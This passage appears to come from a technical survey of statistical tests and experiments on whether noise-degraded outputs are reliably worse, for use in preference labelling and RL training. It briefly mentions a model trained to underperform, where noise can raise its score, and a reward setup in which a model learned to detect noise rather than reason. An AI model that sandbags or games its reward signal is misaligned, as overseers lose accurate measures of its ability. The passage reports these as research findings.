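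For the door robot at the five small levels, the largest value is at 0.05, the correct level. Again using expected results, this value is 2.45 with 20 runs per level and 1.23 with five. The threshold is nearly the same as for survival times, so in a typical case 20 runs would be just enough and five would be too few.

The Mack–Wolfe test shares the main weakness of the trend tests because its null hypothesis is also a flat curve. Suppose a robot succeeds 22% of the time at each of the first four levels and 1.5% of the time at the last. Its curve never rises, but with 100 runs per level, the statistic for a peak at the third level is 2.2, which is significant if the analyst chose that peak in advance. The version of the test for an unknown peak allows the peak to be at the first or last level, so a steadily falling curve also counts as an umbrella.

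A significant umbrella test is therefore a reason to look for a reversal, but it doesn't prove one. Direct evidence of a reversal is a significant rise below the peak and a significant fall above it. There are variants of the test for other kinds of data. *Test of homogeneity for umbrella alternatives in dose-response relationship for Poisson variables* (2003) covers counts, so it could suit the number of mistakes in a text.

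### Fitting the best curve that never rises

A better approach is to test the null hypothesis that quality never rises with noise. Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data among all those that never change direction, without otherwise restricting its shape.

The usual method for fitting a falling curve is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which works through the levels in order. Whenever a level's average is higher than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two levels into a block and assigns their combined average to both. If the block's average is higher than that of the level before it, the algorithm merges again.

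The door robot's success rates are 0, 0.164, 0.217, 0.151 and 0.015. The first two are in the wrong order because the second is higher, so the fit replaces both with their average, 0.082. The third rate is higher than that average, so it joins the block, and the average of the three is 0.127. The fourth is also higher than the block's average, and including it raises the average to 0.133. The last rate is lower, so it stays at 0.015.

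| Epsilon | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0.164 | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.015 |
| Best falling fit | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.015 |

The fit turns the reversal into a tie. An experimenter who looked only at the fitted curve would see a flat stretch followed by a drop, and would not learn that the noiseless robot always fails. Skipping pairs from within the block would remove four of the five backward pairs of levels, but the fit still puts the fifth pair, levels 0 and 0.25, in the wrong order.

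The distance between the fitted falling curve and the raw averages can be used to test for a reversal. A bootstrap version of the test simulates many data sets from a curve that satisfies the null hypothesis, fits a falling curve to each, and counts how often the distance is at least as large as in the real data. The second of the six checkpoints for toxicology claims was a test of this kind.

The p-value depends on the curve used to generate the simulations. A flat curve is the most cautious choice, because chance produces more apparent rises on a flat curve than on a falling one. For the door robot with 20 runs per level, a large-sample approximation gives a p-value of about 0.07 with a flat curve and 0.03 with the fitted one. With 50 runs per level, both are below 0.001.

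*A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50* (Zhang, Holden-Wiltse and colleagues, 2013) applies a related test, devised by Hall and Heckman, to data on drug-resistant HIV. The test fits straight lines to short runs of neighbouring doses, finds the steepest slope in the direction a monotonic curve rules out, and compares it with slopes in data simulated from a flat curve.

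Below about 2,000 nanomolar, the drug efavirenz made one double mutant of the virus multiply faster than it did with no drug. The test rejected a monotone curve (p = 0.007), and the usual sigmoid couldn't be fitted. Researchers often delete such points to make a sigmoid fit, but here deleting them would have left only two observations.

The test is less reliable in small samples than Zhang and colleagues claim. In their simulations with 20 observations and the larger amount of random error, the average p-value was 0.02 to 0.03 for the two deeper dips and 0.08 to 0.11 for the two shallower ones. An average p-value also doesn't show how often the test finds a real dip, which someone planning an experiment needs to know.

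Isotonic regression can also locate a peak. *Extensions of the mTPI and TEQR designs to include non-monotone efficacy*, a paper on cancer trials, applies it to the differences in efficacy between neighbouring doses and looks for the point where they change sign. The door robot's differences are +16, +5, −7 and −14 percentage points, which puts the peak at 0.05. The method assumes that these differences fall from each level to the next, so it would handle a curve with two peaks badly.

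The same fit can find the end of a flat stretch. In *A non-parametric framework for estimating threshold limit values*, Salanti and Ulm (2005) treat each step in the fitted curve as a possible threshold to look for the level of workplace dust at which chronic bronchitis becomes more common. In a ranking by number of errors, the equivalent would be the smallest number of errors that makes a noticeable difference.

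### Why a parabola misleads

Social scientists usually test for a reversal by fitting a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², and checking whether c differs significantly from zero. But a parabola can't level off. If the data rise steeply and then flatten, the closest parabola often turns downward, even though the data never do.

Wang and colleagues generated dances at five noise levels, and the dances' distance from human movement grew at every step. Yet the best-fitting parabola peaks at a noise level of 0.85 and then turns down, which wrongly suggests that the noisiest dances became slightly more natural again. The sharp rise in distance between the first two levels causes this downturn.

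In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalyzes data from a psychology paper that surveyed 188 employees and their supervisors. The paper reported, based on a significant squared term, that creative workers do their best work with moderate use of AI. About 38% of the employees scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the employees who scored between 1 and 2, the downturn at the top of the scale disappeared, although the data there had not changed.

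As an alternative, Simonsohn (2017) introduced the two-lines test in *Two-lines*. It fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The test finds a reversal if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant on its own. The lines don't have to meet, because each is only meant to estimate the average slope on its side. On the creativity data, the test gives p = 0.81.

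Choosing where to split the data is difficult. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the split to give more data to the weaker line, which makes a real reversal easier to detect. In simulations, it did better than splitting at the parabola's peak. Fitting a parabola alone produced false reversals in up to 100% of simulated data sets under some realistic conditions, such as when the true curve was a logarithm.

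After the test appeared, a reader named Yair Heller found a case where it gave false positives about 20% of the time, because the data were noisier in one segment than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this with "robust" standard errors, which allow the spread to vary. The fix is essential for success rates, because the results of a robot that always fails have no spread, while the results of one that succeeds 22% of the time have a lot.

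The two-lines test also needs several levels on each side of the peak. With the 20 levels Brown and colleagues used for their robots, only level 0 would fall below the door robot's peak, and one level can't determine a slope.

### Curves with room for a bump

Tests can find a reversal, but an experimenter may also want to know where the peak is, how high it is and at what noise level the benefit ends. A fitted curve with the right kind of shape can estimate all three.

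Most dose–response work starts with the four-parameter log-logistic curve. In the notation of *Phytotoxicity and hormesis in common mobile organic compounds*, it is

quality(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + (x/e)^b).

Here d is the quality without any perturbation, c the quality at very high levels, e the level at which half the drop has happened, and b the steepness. The sigmoid in Self-Supervised Reward Regression is nearly the same curve but uses the noise level instead of its logarithm, and neither curve can change direction.

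Brain and Cousens added a term that grows in proportion to the dose:

quality(x) = c + (d − c + fx) / (1 + (x/e)^b).

At low levels the denominator is close to 1, so quality rises with slope f. If b is greater than 1, the denominator grows faster than the numerator at higher levels, and quality falls. Setting f to zero gives the ordinary curve, so you can test for a low-dose benefit by checking whether the confidence interval for f lies above zero. Once f is in the model, e no longer marks the halfway point.

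Cedergreen and colleagues couldn't find a significant low-dose benefit in any of 51 herbicide data sets with this model, so they replaced fx with f × exp(−1/x^a). The new term starts near zero and never exceeds f. The revised model fitted 69% of the same data sets adequately. Experiments rarely have enough doses to estimate the exponent a, so researchers usually choose a fixed value. For example, *Transgenerational Shifts in Reproduction Hormesis in Green Peach Aphid* sets it to 0.25.

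The Brain–Cousens curve can fit the door robot's success rates reasonably well. With c = d = 0, f = 7.9, b = 2.5 and e = 0.055, it gives 0%, 15%, 22%, 14% and 4% at the five levels, compared with true rates of 0%, 16%, 22%, 15% and 2%. But the curve's slope at zero is f, or 7.9, while the true slope is 12.5. A close fit at the five levels therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how fast quality rises at first.

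Belz and Piepho (2012), in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, compared the two models on 23 data sets in which low doses seemed to make plant roots grow longer. The Cedergreen model was better for eight, the Brain–Cousens model was better for six, and both did well on another eight. On the remaining data set, neither model's fit showed a significant benefit from low doses, although roots were significantly longer at two doses than in untreated plants when compared directly.

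The choice of model can greatly change the estimates of important doses, such as the one with the greatest benefit. When the Brain–Cousens and Cedergreen curves both fitted well, their estimates differed by at most 26%, but when one fitted badly, they differed by up to 1,768%. Goodness of fit didn't always settle the choice. On five data sets, the Cedergreen curve fitted the points more closely but missed the low-dose benefit that the Brain–Cousens curve detected. Belz and Piepho sensibly recommend checking a plot as well as the statistics.

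Pharmacologists who run clinical trials often use MCP-Mod ("multiple comparison procedure and modelling"), which doesn't require them to commit to one curve. Before the trial, they list several shapes the response might have. *Overcoming Model Uncertainty* gives formulas for common candidates, including a straight line, a curve that rises and levels off, and a "beta" curve that rises and then falls.

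Each candidate gets its own test, built to be as sensitive as possible to that shape. As *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* sets out, the statistic is

T = Σ cᵢȳᵢ / (S √(Σ cᵢ²/nᵢ)).

Here ȳᵢ is the average at level i, nᵢ is the number of observations there, and S is the standard deviation within levels. The weight cᵢ is proportional to nᵢ times the amount by which the candidate curve at that level exceeds its overall average, so levels where the curve is high get large positive weights. The analyst concludes that there is a response if the largest T exceeds a threshold adjusted for the number of candidates, then fits one or more of the significant shapes to estimate doses.

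With 20 runs per level, a candidate with exactly the door robot's shape would score 2.8 on expected results, compared with 2.45 for the Mack–Wolfe test. A good guess about the shape therefore makes a peak somewhat easier to detect. But the null hypothesis is again a flat curve, so a significant score for a peaked candidate doesn't rule out a monotone curve.

Fixing the candidate curves in advance also guards against choosing one to match the data. One objection to the step function in the bisphenol A study of rat mammary glands was that it had been chosen that way. *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* adds that engineers often use step functions for sudden changes over time, but biologists rarely do.

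### Averaging models when data are scarce

With few observations, several curves may fit about equally well, some with a bump and some without. Model averaging combines them all, giving more weight to the better ones. The weights are commonly set in proportion to exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is a score that is lower for a better fit and higher for extra parameters. A model whose AIC is 2 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

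Kim and Sanders (2017), in *Model Averaging with AIC Weights for Hypothesis Testing of Hormesis*, test for low-dose benefits in small samples with yes-or-no outcomes. They use AIC weights to average models that assume little about the shape of the curve, because when a model fully specifies the curve, high-dose data can have too much influence on the conclusion about low doses.

*Inference for the existence of hormetic dose–response relationships in toxicology studies* (Kim, Bartell and Gillen, 2016) takes a Bayesian approach. In one model, the risk of cancer is lowest without the chemical and rises with every dose. In each of the others, the risk is lowest at a different dose. The first model starts with a probability of one half, and the others share the rest. The method then uses the data to update these probabilities.

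They simulated experiments with six doses and 50 animals per dose. For most kinds of dip, a data set with a real dip had an 88 to 97% chance of getting a higher probability of a dip than one without. For the shortest dip, the chance was only 65%. Guessing would give 50% in every case. Results were generally worse with 30 animals per dose.

The probabilities are badly inflated, though. When the true curve was flat at the lowest three doses and then rose, the averaged models gave an average probability of 82% that there was a dip. For a curve that rose very slowly at first, the average was 85%. This is probably because, when several low doses carry about the same risk, chance often makes one of them look safer than no dose. Flat stretches are common in degradation ranking, so this method would raise many false alarms unless the experimenter set the threshold using simulations.

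Kim and colleagues also applied the method to rats injected with cadmium. Testicular tumours appeared in 8 of 45 untreated rats (18%) and 11 of 119 rats at the four lowest doses (9%). The averaged models gave a probability of nearly 100% that there was a dip. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the dip may be real, but "nearly 100%" overstates the evidence for it.

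### How many runs it takes

The calculations for the door robot have mostly used expected results, but real success rates vary by chance. To tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs needed at each noise level is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The door robot succeeds 21.7% of the time at a noise level of 0.05 and 16.4% at 0.02. Telling these apart takes about 845 runs at each level. The answer is sensitive to the gap, because the formula divides by its square. Rounding the rates to 22% and 16% would reduce it to 670.

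Even with 20 runs per level, the larger of the two numbers Brown and colleagues used, the two observed rates would be in the wrong order about one time in four.

The most harmful reversal, between level 0 and the other levels, is much easier to detect. With Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, about 35 runs per level are enough to tell 0% from 21.7% with the same reliability. The chance of detecting this difference is 45% with 20 runs per level and about 1% with five.

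### A pilot study for degradation-ranked data

A pilot study needs to find the pairs of levels with unreliable labels before training uses them, but it doesn't need to measure the whole response curve.

The levels should include zero and several small values, because a weak policy is most likely to benefit from a little noise. Levels of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would cover a wide range, with most of them near zero. For text, the levels would be small numbers of errors, starting with the untouched answer. *Hormesis* notes that finding the range in which low doses help usually takes preliminary experiments, so it makes sense to run a rough first round and then add levels wherever the curve seems to bend.

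Someone then has to judge a sample of outputs from each level without knowing the level. If the same item can be used to produce outputs at two levels, the judge should see both versions side by side. If quality is a graded score, the average drop is half a standard deviation, and the scores of two versions of an item have a correlation of 0.9, fewer than ten items are enough to detect the drop. With unrelated outputs, about 63 outputs per level are needed.

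If the judge only picks the better version, 40 comparisons are enough to tell a win rate of about 72% for the original from chance, but a win rate of 55% takes about 780. Comparing each of seven damaged levels with the original 40 times makes 280 comparisons, or about $364 at the $1.30 per human judgement mentioned earlier. That is little to spend on checking a rule that may label tens of thousands of pairs. Levels that will later be paired with each other also need direct comparisons, because they may all be worse than the original and still be in the wrong order.

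The experimenter should report the pilot's results separately for each type of item, such as proofs, factual answers and stories, because an edit that damages one type may improve another. They should choose the types before seeing the results. Testing five types at the 5% level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each type at the 1% level lowers that chance but requires about 50% more comparisons.

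A test that finds no reversal doesn't show that the labels are right, especially in a small pilot. It is safer to require evidence that the labels are right, as Hothorn's strict test does. For example, the experimenter could keep a pair of levels only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels lies entirely above 60%. With 40 comparisons, the less perturbed version would have to win at least 31.

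The last step is to estimate where the peak could be. The experimenter can resample the pilot data many times, fit each resampled dataset with a curve that rises and then falls, and record the range of peaks. A single estimate isn't reliable enough, because with 40 runs per level, the door robot's best observed level would be its true best level only a little over half the time.

At the five small levels, all three pairs with both levels at or below the peak of 0.05 are backwards. Two of the four pairs with one level below the peak and one above it are also backwards. The three pairs with both levels at or above the peak are in the right order. Any pair with a level below a possible peak should therefore be dropped. Swapping the labels of pairs below the peak would save some data, but it would create new errors if the pilot's estimate of the peak was wrong, and replacement pairs take little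 effort to make.

The table compares several filters for these levels. As before, the last column covers pairs of runs in which exactly one succeeds.

| Pairs kept | Backward pairs of levels | Runs wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 of 10 | 51% |
| Only those from different isotonic blocks | 1 of 4 | 9% |
| Only those with both levels at or above the peak | 0 of 3 | 21% |
| The same, without 0.05 against 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 6% |

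Removing every backward pair of levels still leaves 21% of these labels wrong, mainly because levels 0.05 and 0.10 have similar success rates, so chance often puts their runs in the wrong order. A peak filter therefore works best with a minimum gap between levels, like the 0.3 that Brown and colleagues required for their robots.

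## Noise that worsens answers but improves reinforcement learning

A judge in a pilot study can tell whether noise made an answer worse, but not whether the answer is useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on answers it has sampled itself. Noise during sampling can make those answers correct less often and still produce a model that performs better when it is later run without noise.

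Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to one question, a program gives each a reward r (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not), and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

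Noise that worsens a model's answers can therefore help it learn more. Suppose a model gets a question right 95% of the time and samples answers in groups of eight. All eight are right in 66% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those. If noise cuts its accuracy to 80%, all eight are right in only 17% of groups, so the model can learn from far more of them. Noise may also lead the model to solutions it would rarely try otherwise, which is the explanation researchers usually give. With too much noise, every answer is wrong and the model again learns nothing.

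### Rounding a model's weights

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but adds rounding errors. *QeRL* (2025) rounds the weights to 4 bits, freezes them, and trains a small set of extra weights called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The rounding errors spread the model's probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Entropy measures that spread:

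H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each token. With two possible tokens, a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a 70–30 split has 0.61.

Rounding errors stay the same throughout training, so the method adds random noise that fades. Training has ten stages, numbered 0 to 9. Stage 0 has only the rounding errors, and stage k after that has added noise with standard deviation

σ(k) = 0.01 × (0.0005/0.01)^((k − 1)/9),

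which shrinks by about 28% per stage. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are three ways of storing a weight in 4 bits.

| Weights | 3B before training | 3B after | 7B before training | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 61.2% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 88.1% |
| NF4 | 57.5% | 76.1% | 70.5% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4 | 59.8% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 86.4% |
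| NVFP4 | 59.4% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 with added noise | 59.4% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 90.8% |

Every rounded model scored lower than the 16-bit model at the start of training. Of the three formats, only NVFP4 produced models that scored higher by the end, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 4-bit models "consistently outperform" 16-bit ones.

The comparison also isn't quite even, because the 4-bit models trained at twice the learning rate of the 16-bit models, which collapsed at higher rates. At equal rates, the 4-bit models' lead was marginal. Some of the gain may therefore come from tolerating faster training rather than from exploring more.

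On harder maths benchmarks, the added noise raised the average score from 40.5% to 42.0% for a 14B model and from 41.4% to 45.6% for a 32B model, but lowered it from 37.0% to 36.4% for the 7B model. *QeRL* compares schedules for reducing the noise but reports no results for different starting strengths, so performance can't be plotted against starting strength.

*The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from rounding. Training with 4-bit weights gave lower scores than full-precision training at all four model sizes, although the difference at 4B was small (0.554 versus 0.555). These results are compatible with the NVFP4 results, because the full-precision runs updated every weight, and the NVFP4 models didn't quite match that kind of training either (full-weight training reached 84.4% at 3B and 91.2% at 7B).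 A method with 8-bit rounding did worse than the 4-bit one at three of the four sizes, even though 8-bit rounding distorts the weights less. The methods also differed in which weights they trained, so rounding may not explain the gap.

Noise can harm training when one version of the model samples the answers and another learns from them. *QaRL* (2026) reports that sampling at low precision and updating at full precision makes training unstable, and that long answers fill with repeated, garbled text. Matching the training side to the low-precision sampler raised maths scores by 5.5 points.

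Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, correct for the mismatch instead. They add random noise to the weights, keep it fixed while the model writes its answers, and use those answers to update the noiseless weights. Each token's contribution to the update is multiplied by

min(probability under the clean model / probability under the noisy model, C),

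where the cap C stops a few unusual tokens from dominating. They increase the noise when two trial answers are similar and the model is confident. The method raised the chance that at least one of many answers was right, with up to 256 tries per question. That is a particular kind of training value, and a setting that is best for 256 tries need not be best for one.

The most extreme rounding showed little sign of a benefit. In *BitRL* (2026), models with 1-bit weights scored lower than 16-bit models on every task except MountainCar, a driving problem with rare rewards, where they scored 6% higher. *BitRL* suggests that noise helped exploration there. But scores varied 1.4 times as much between runs with 1-bit weights, so one higher score could easily be chance.

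### Distorting the image for half of the answers

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) report the clearest response curve in *NoisyRollout*. They trained a 7B vision-language model on 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams. For each problem, the model wrote six answers from the clean diagram and six from a copy with Gaussian noise. The update treated all 12 as one group of answers to the clean diagram.

The noise strength at training step t was

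α(t) = α₀ × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−30(t − 40)/60))],

with 60 steps in total. The noise stays near its initial strength α₀ for the first 30 steps, falls to half at step 40 and is almost gone by step 50. Without this fading, training broke down around step 45 and accuracy on the geometry test fell from 54.9% to 43.9%.

At the start of training, the mixed groups had lower accuracy than groups from clean images alone, but accuracy ended up higher. Liu and colleagues tried seven initial noise strengths. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on clean images.

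| Initial noise | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 550 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry test | 51.4% | 52.7% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 54.9% | 39.6% | training diverged |
| Average of five other benchmarks | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 59.2% | 57.7% | training diverged |

At 550, geometry accuracy was back to roughly the untrained model's 39.4%. Beyond 500, the images were so distorted that answers based on them earned almost no reward.

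The rise is larger than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues repeated training at noise settings of 0 and 500 with four different orderings of the data. On the five other benchmarks, the runs averaged 57.0–57.5% without noise and 58.4–59.2% with it. If noise made no difference, all four noisy runs would beat all four clean ones only 1 time in 70. The noisy run in the table was the best of its four, so the gain is probably closer to 1.6 points than 2.

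The 15-point drop on the geometry test between 500 and 550 is also much larger than the variation between runs, which was about one point. So there is a peak, but its position is uncertain because the only run at 400 averaged 58.1%, just below the weakest run at 500.

Other curves from the same study are less decisive. On a second training set, noise levels of 0, 300, 400, 450 and 500 gave averages of 57.9%, 58.5%, 58.3%, 59.4% and 58.7%, from one run each. The rise to 450 is probably real, but the drop after it could be chance. Changing how many of the 12 answers came from noisy images gave this curve, averaged over all six tests:

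| Noisy answers out of 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.3% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

A model trained only on answers to distorted images still beat one trained only on answers to clean images. Sampling more randomly without distorting the images helped much less, with the average staying between 55.5% and 56.7% at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.4.

Ranking the seven noise settings on the assumption that less noise produces a better model puts 10 of the 21 pairs in the wrong order on the geometry test, including every pair with both settings at or below 500. On the other benchmarks, it puts 12 pairs in the wrong order, and one pair is tied. Some of the small differences may be chance, but the difference between 0 and 500 isn't, and it is enough to show that the ranking is wrong.

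Answers from distorted images were worse on average, so the result doesn't refute ranking single answers by noise. A label that prefers an answer from the clean image will usually be right. But even if the labels are correct, it doesn't follow that the training run with the least noise is the best.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method close to degradation ranking, subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every noisy answer. Training soon diverged, and they report that the model had learned to tell noisy answers from clean ones instead of to reason better. The dance reward model described earlier was similarly good at detecting noise.

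### Noise in the model's hidden states

Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, kept the same training pipeline but moved the noise from the image to the hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads the question. For a hidden state h with d entries, they use

noisy h = h + σ × (‖h‖/√d) × ε,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and ε is a vector of standard normal random numbers. At σ = 0.2, the state moves by about a fifth of its own length. The noise enters after the last layer, so it directly affects only the choice of the answer's first token.

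| Initial σ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five maths and perception benchmarks | 52.0% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 50.7% | 53.5% |

This curve has no clear peak. Jerge and colleagues ran two seeds only at 0 and 0.2, where the averages were 51.9% and 52.8%. The two runs at each setting differed by at most 0.4 points, so the small gain at 0.2 is probably real. The dip at 0.4 comes entirely from one erratic benchmark, so further runs could change the curve's shape.

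The best setting also depends on the test. The model trained at 0.5 had the highest maths average, but it did significantly worse than the noiseless one on five tests of general ability (p = 0.0007). The model trained at 0.2 showed no measurable loss.

In another experiment, the noisy answers came in pairs whose noise was identical except for its sign. Each answer on its own still had the usual distribution of noise, but the two-seed average fell from 52.8% to 50.3%, below the result of training without noise. Two settings with the same noise strength can therefore produce quite different models, which a ranking by strength cannot distinguish.

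Jerge and colleagues also reran the image-noise method. It raised the average score on the five benchmarks from 52.0% to 56.2%, mostly because of a 15-point gain on the same erratic benchmark. The other four improved by an average of 1.4 points. In-domain geometry accuracy fell from 52.9% to 52.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The rerun therefore reproduced the method's benefit outside the training domain but not within it.

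Their explanation for the gains starts from a useful piece of algebra. With equal numbers of clean and noisy answers, the advantage of a clean answer is

(r − clean average)/s + (clean average − noisy average)/(2s),

where s is the standard deviation of the whole group. For a noisy answer, the noisy average replaces the clean one in the first term, and the second term is subtracted. Jerge and colleagues argue that the second term rewards the clean half whenever noise does harm, which pushes the model towards answers that survive the noise.

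But the noise level never changes the credit for an individual answer. Suppose four of six clean answers and two of six noisy ones are correct. The overall average and s are both 0.5. A correct clean answer gets 0.67 + 0.33 = 1, and a correct noisy answer gets 1.33 − 0.33 = 1. The clean half gets more total credit only because it contains more correct answers. Neither this method nor the image-noise method assumes that noise makes an answer worse.

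### Using the noise level to judge the answer

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyGRPO*, do make that assumption. Each answer gets its own noise level n, drawn uniformly between 0 (the original image) and 1 (almost pure noise). Before checking the answer, the method estimates its quality as 1 − n. It then combines this estimate with the observed reward:

combined score = (1 − w) × reward + w × (1 − n).

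The method first rescales both the rewards and the values of 1 − n so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group. The weight comes from a Bayesian formula that trusts the less uncertain source more. With the paper's settings, it is

w = 0.1 / (0.1 + v), where v = 0.01 / (0.01 + variance of the rewards).

When half of the answers in a group are right and rewards are 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, so w is about 0.72. The noise level then counts for much more than whether the answer was right. Here is a group of four in which the two noisiest answers happen to be right.

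| Noise level | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Rescaled reward | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rescaled 1 − n | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Combined score | +0.69 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.69 |

Training on this group makes the wrong answers more likely and the right ones less likely. With these four levels and two right answers, the final order always matches the noise order, whichever two are right, and the reward changes only the gaps. If only one answer is right, w falls to 0.66, and the right answer can rank above a wrong answer one noise level lower, but not two levels lower.

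If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all equal, and the noise order alone decides the update. Qiu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group. They also want to reward good reasoning when all the final answers are right. But if the noise order is wrong, nothing in a group with equal rewards can correct it.

Many of the training questions are open-ended, and their rewards measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer. These rewards can be close together, and with a standard deviation of 0.04, for example, w is only about 0.10. The noise level therefore matters most when the rewards differ sharply. Qiu and colleagues reason that a large spread in rewards shows that noise is affecting the answers, but answers can also differ by chance. The formula does not account for whether the noisier answers in the group were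 worse.

They did check the assumption across the training data. In the raw results, accuracy fell as noise increased, but only up to a noise level of 0.3. After they rescaled rewards within each question, rewards fell as noise increased across the whole range. Differences in question difficulty had obscured the trend. This supports comparing answers to the same question, as recommended earlier for edited text. But the result concerns averages, so it doesn't show how many individual pairs are in the right order.

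The method also improved the trained models. On MMStar, a general test of image understanding, a 3B model averaged 55.4% before training, 54.5% after ordinary GRPO and 58.2% after NoisyGRPO. For a 7B model, the figures were 63.2%, 62.6% and 65.8%. Qiu and colleagues chose their settings using MMStar scores, which probably inflates these results, but both models beat ordinary GRPO on a separate test of real-world images, by 3.2 and 2.3 points.

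Adding the same image noise without using it to judge answers made training worse. This may still be consistent with the gains from mixing clean and noisy images, because here the noise could reach almost pure static, didn't fade during training, and affected every answer. The image-noise curve above suggests that noise this strong would do harm.

It is less clear why favouring less noisy answers worked here when a penalty of only 0.1 had made training diverge. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have tested, is that NoisyGRPO penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, while the image-noise method does not.

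The assumption is weakest where noise doesn't affect the answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this for coarse perception, such as recognising the overall scene, where a blurry image is often good enough. After training, both models scored slightly lower on those questions, by 0.8 and 0.5 points, though their average scores rose. The order can even reverse for a model trained to underperform, because noise may disrupt the underperformance and raise the model's score.

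## Language pairs in which the degraded answer is not worse

Editing a text, like adding noise to an image, doesn't make the answer worse if it doesn't change anything the answer depends on. How often this happens depends on how the developer makes the rejected answer.

### Four ways to make a rejected answer

The most direct way to degrade a good answer is to insert an error into it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model do this in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name with a related but wrong one, and reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users.

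A developer can also ask a model for a worse answer and let it decide what to change. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this by telling the model which qualities to make worse, for instance by asking it to rewrite a summary with poorer coverage and accuracy.

Another option is to alter the prompt. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLCD, in which a model answers the same question twice under contrasting instructions. If one instruction is to be helpful and the other is to be unhelpful, the reply to the first becomes the chosen answer.

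The last method uses a smaller model. A model with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion answer the same maths problem, and the developer marks the larger model's answer as chosen without checking the arithmetic.

These methods differ in how much the two answers have in common. Inserting an error leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which makes the labels more reliable, as the calculation for correlated pairs showed. When two models of different sizes write separate answers, ordinary variation between the answers can easily outweigh the effect of model size.

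### Edits that do no harm

Some edits leave the text unchanged. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) corrupts the passages that a language model looks up before it answers, by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. Many passages had no number to change or no name on the substitution list, so the study records both how many edits each rule was asked to make and how many it made. An earlier version also had a rounding formula that turned a requested level of zero into one corrupted passage, so a control meant to be undamaged would have contained an error.

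A simple text comparison can catch unchanged answers without a judge, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) showed by planting 20 unchanged sentences in a set of 50. But a text comparison can't catch an edit that changes the words and keeps the meaning, such as replacing "Buzz Aldrin" with "Edwin Aldrin".

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators check whether corrupting 96 answers had made them wrong. Of 64 answers to hard prompts, such as programming and maths questions, the edit had made 92% wrong and had clearly failed in only one. Of 32 pieces of creative writing, it had made only 59% wrong and left the other 13 valid. Swapping cause and effect makes an explanation false, but it may just turn a story into a different story. Because the sample is small, the true share made wrong in creative writing could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, but the gap between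 the two categories is too large to be chance.

They also had a language model compare each corrupted answer with the original.

| Edit | Original preferred | Corrupted preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect swapped | 96.6% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Crucial detail deleted | 98.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Name replaced | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Logical condition reversed | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The judge rated the corrupted answer equal or better in 0.6% to 3.5% of cases, depending on the edit. These rates may make the method look better than it is, because a judge that sees both versions side by side may reject the edited one even when the edit is harmless.

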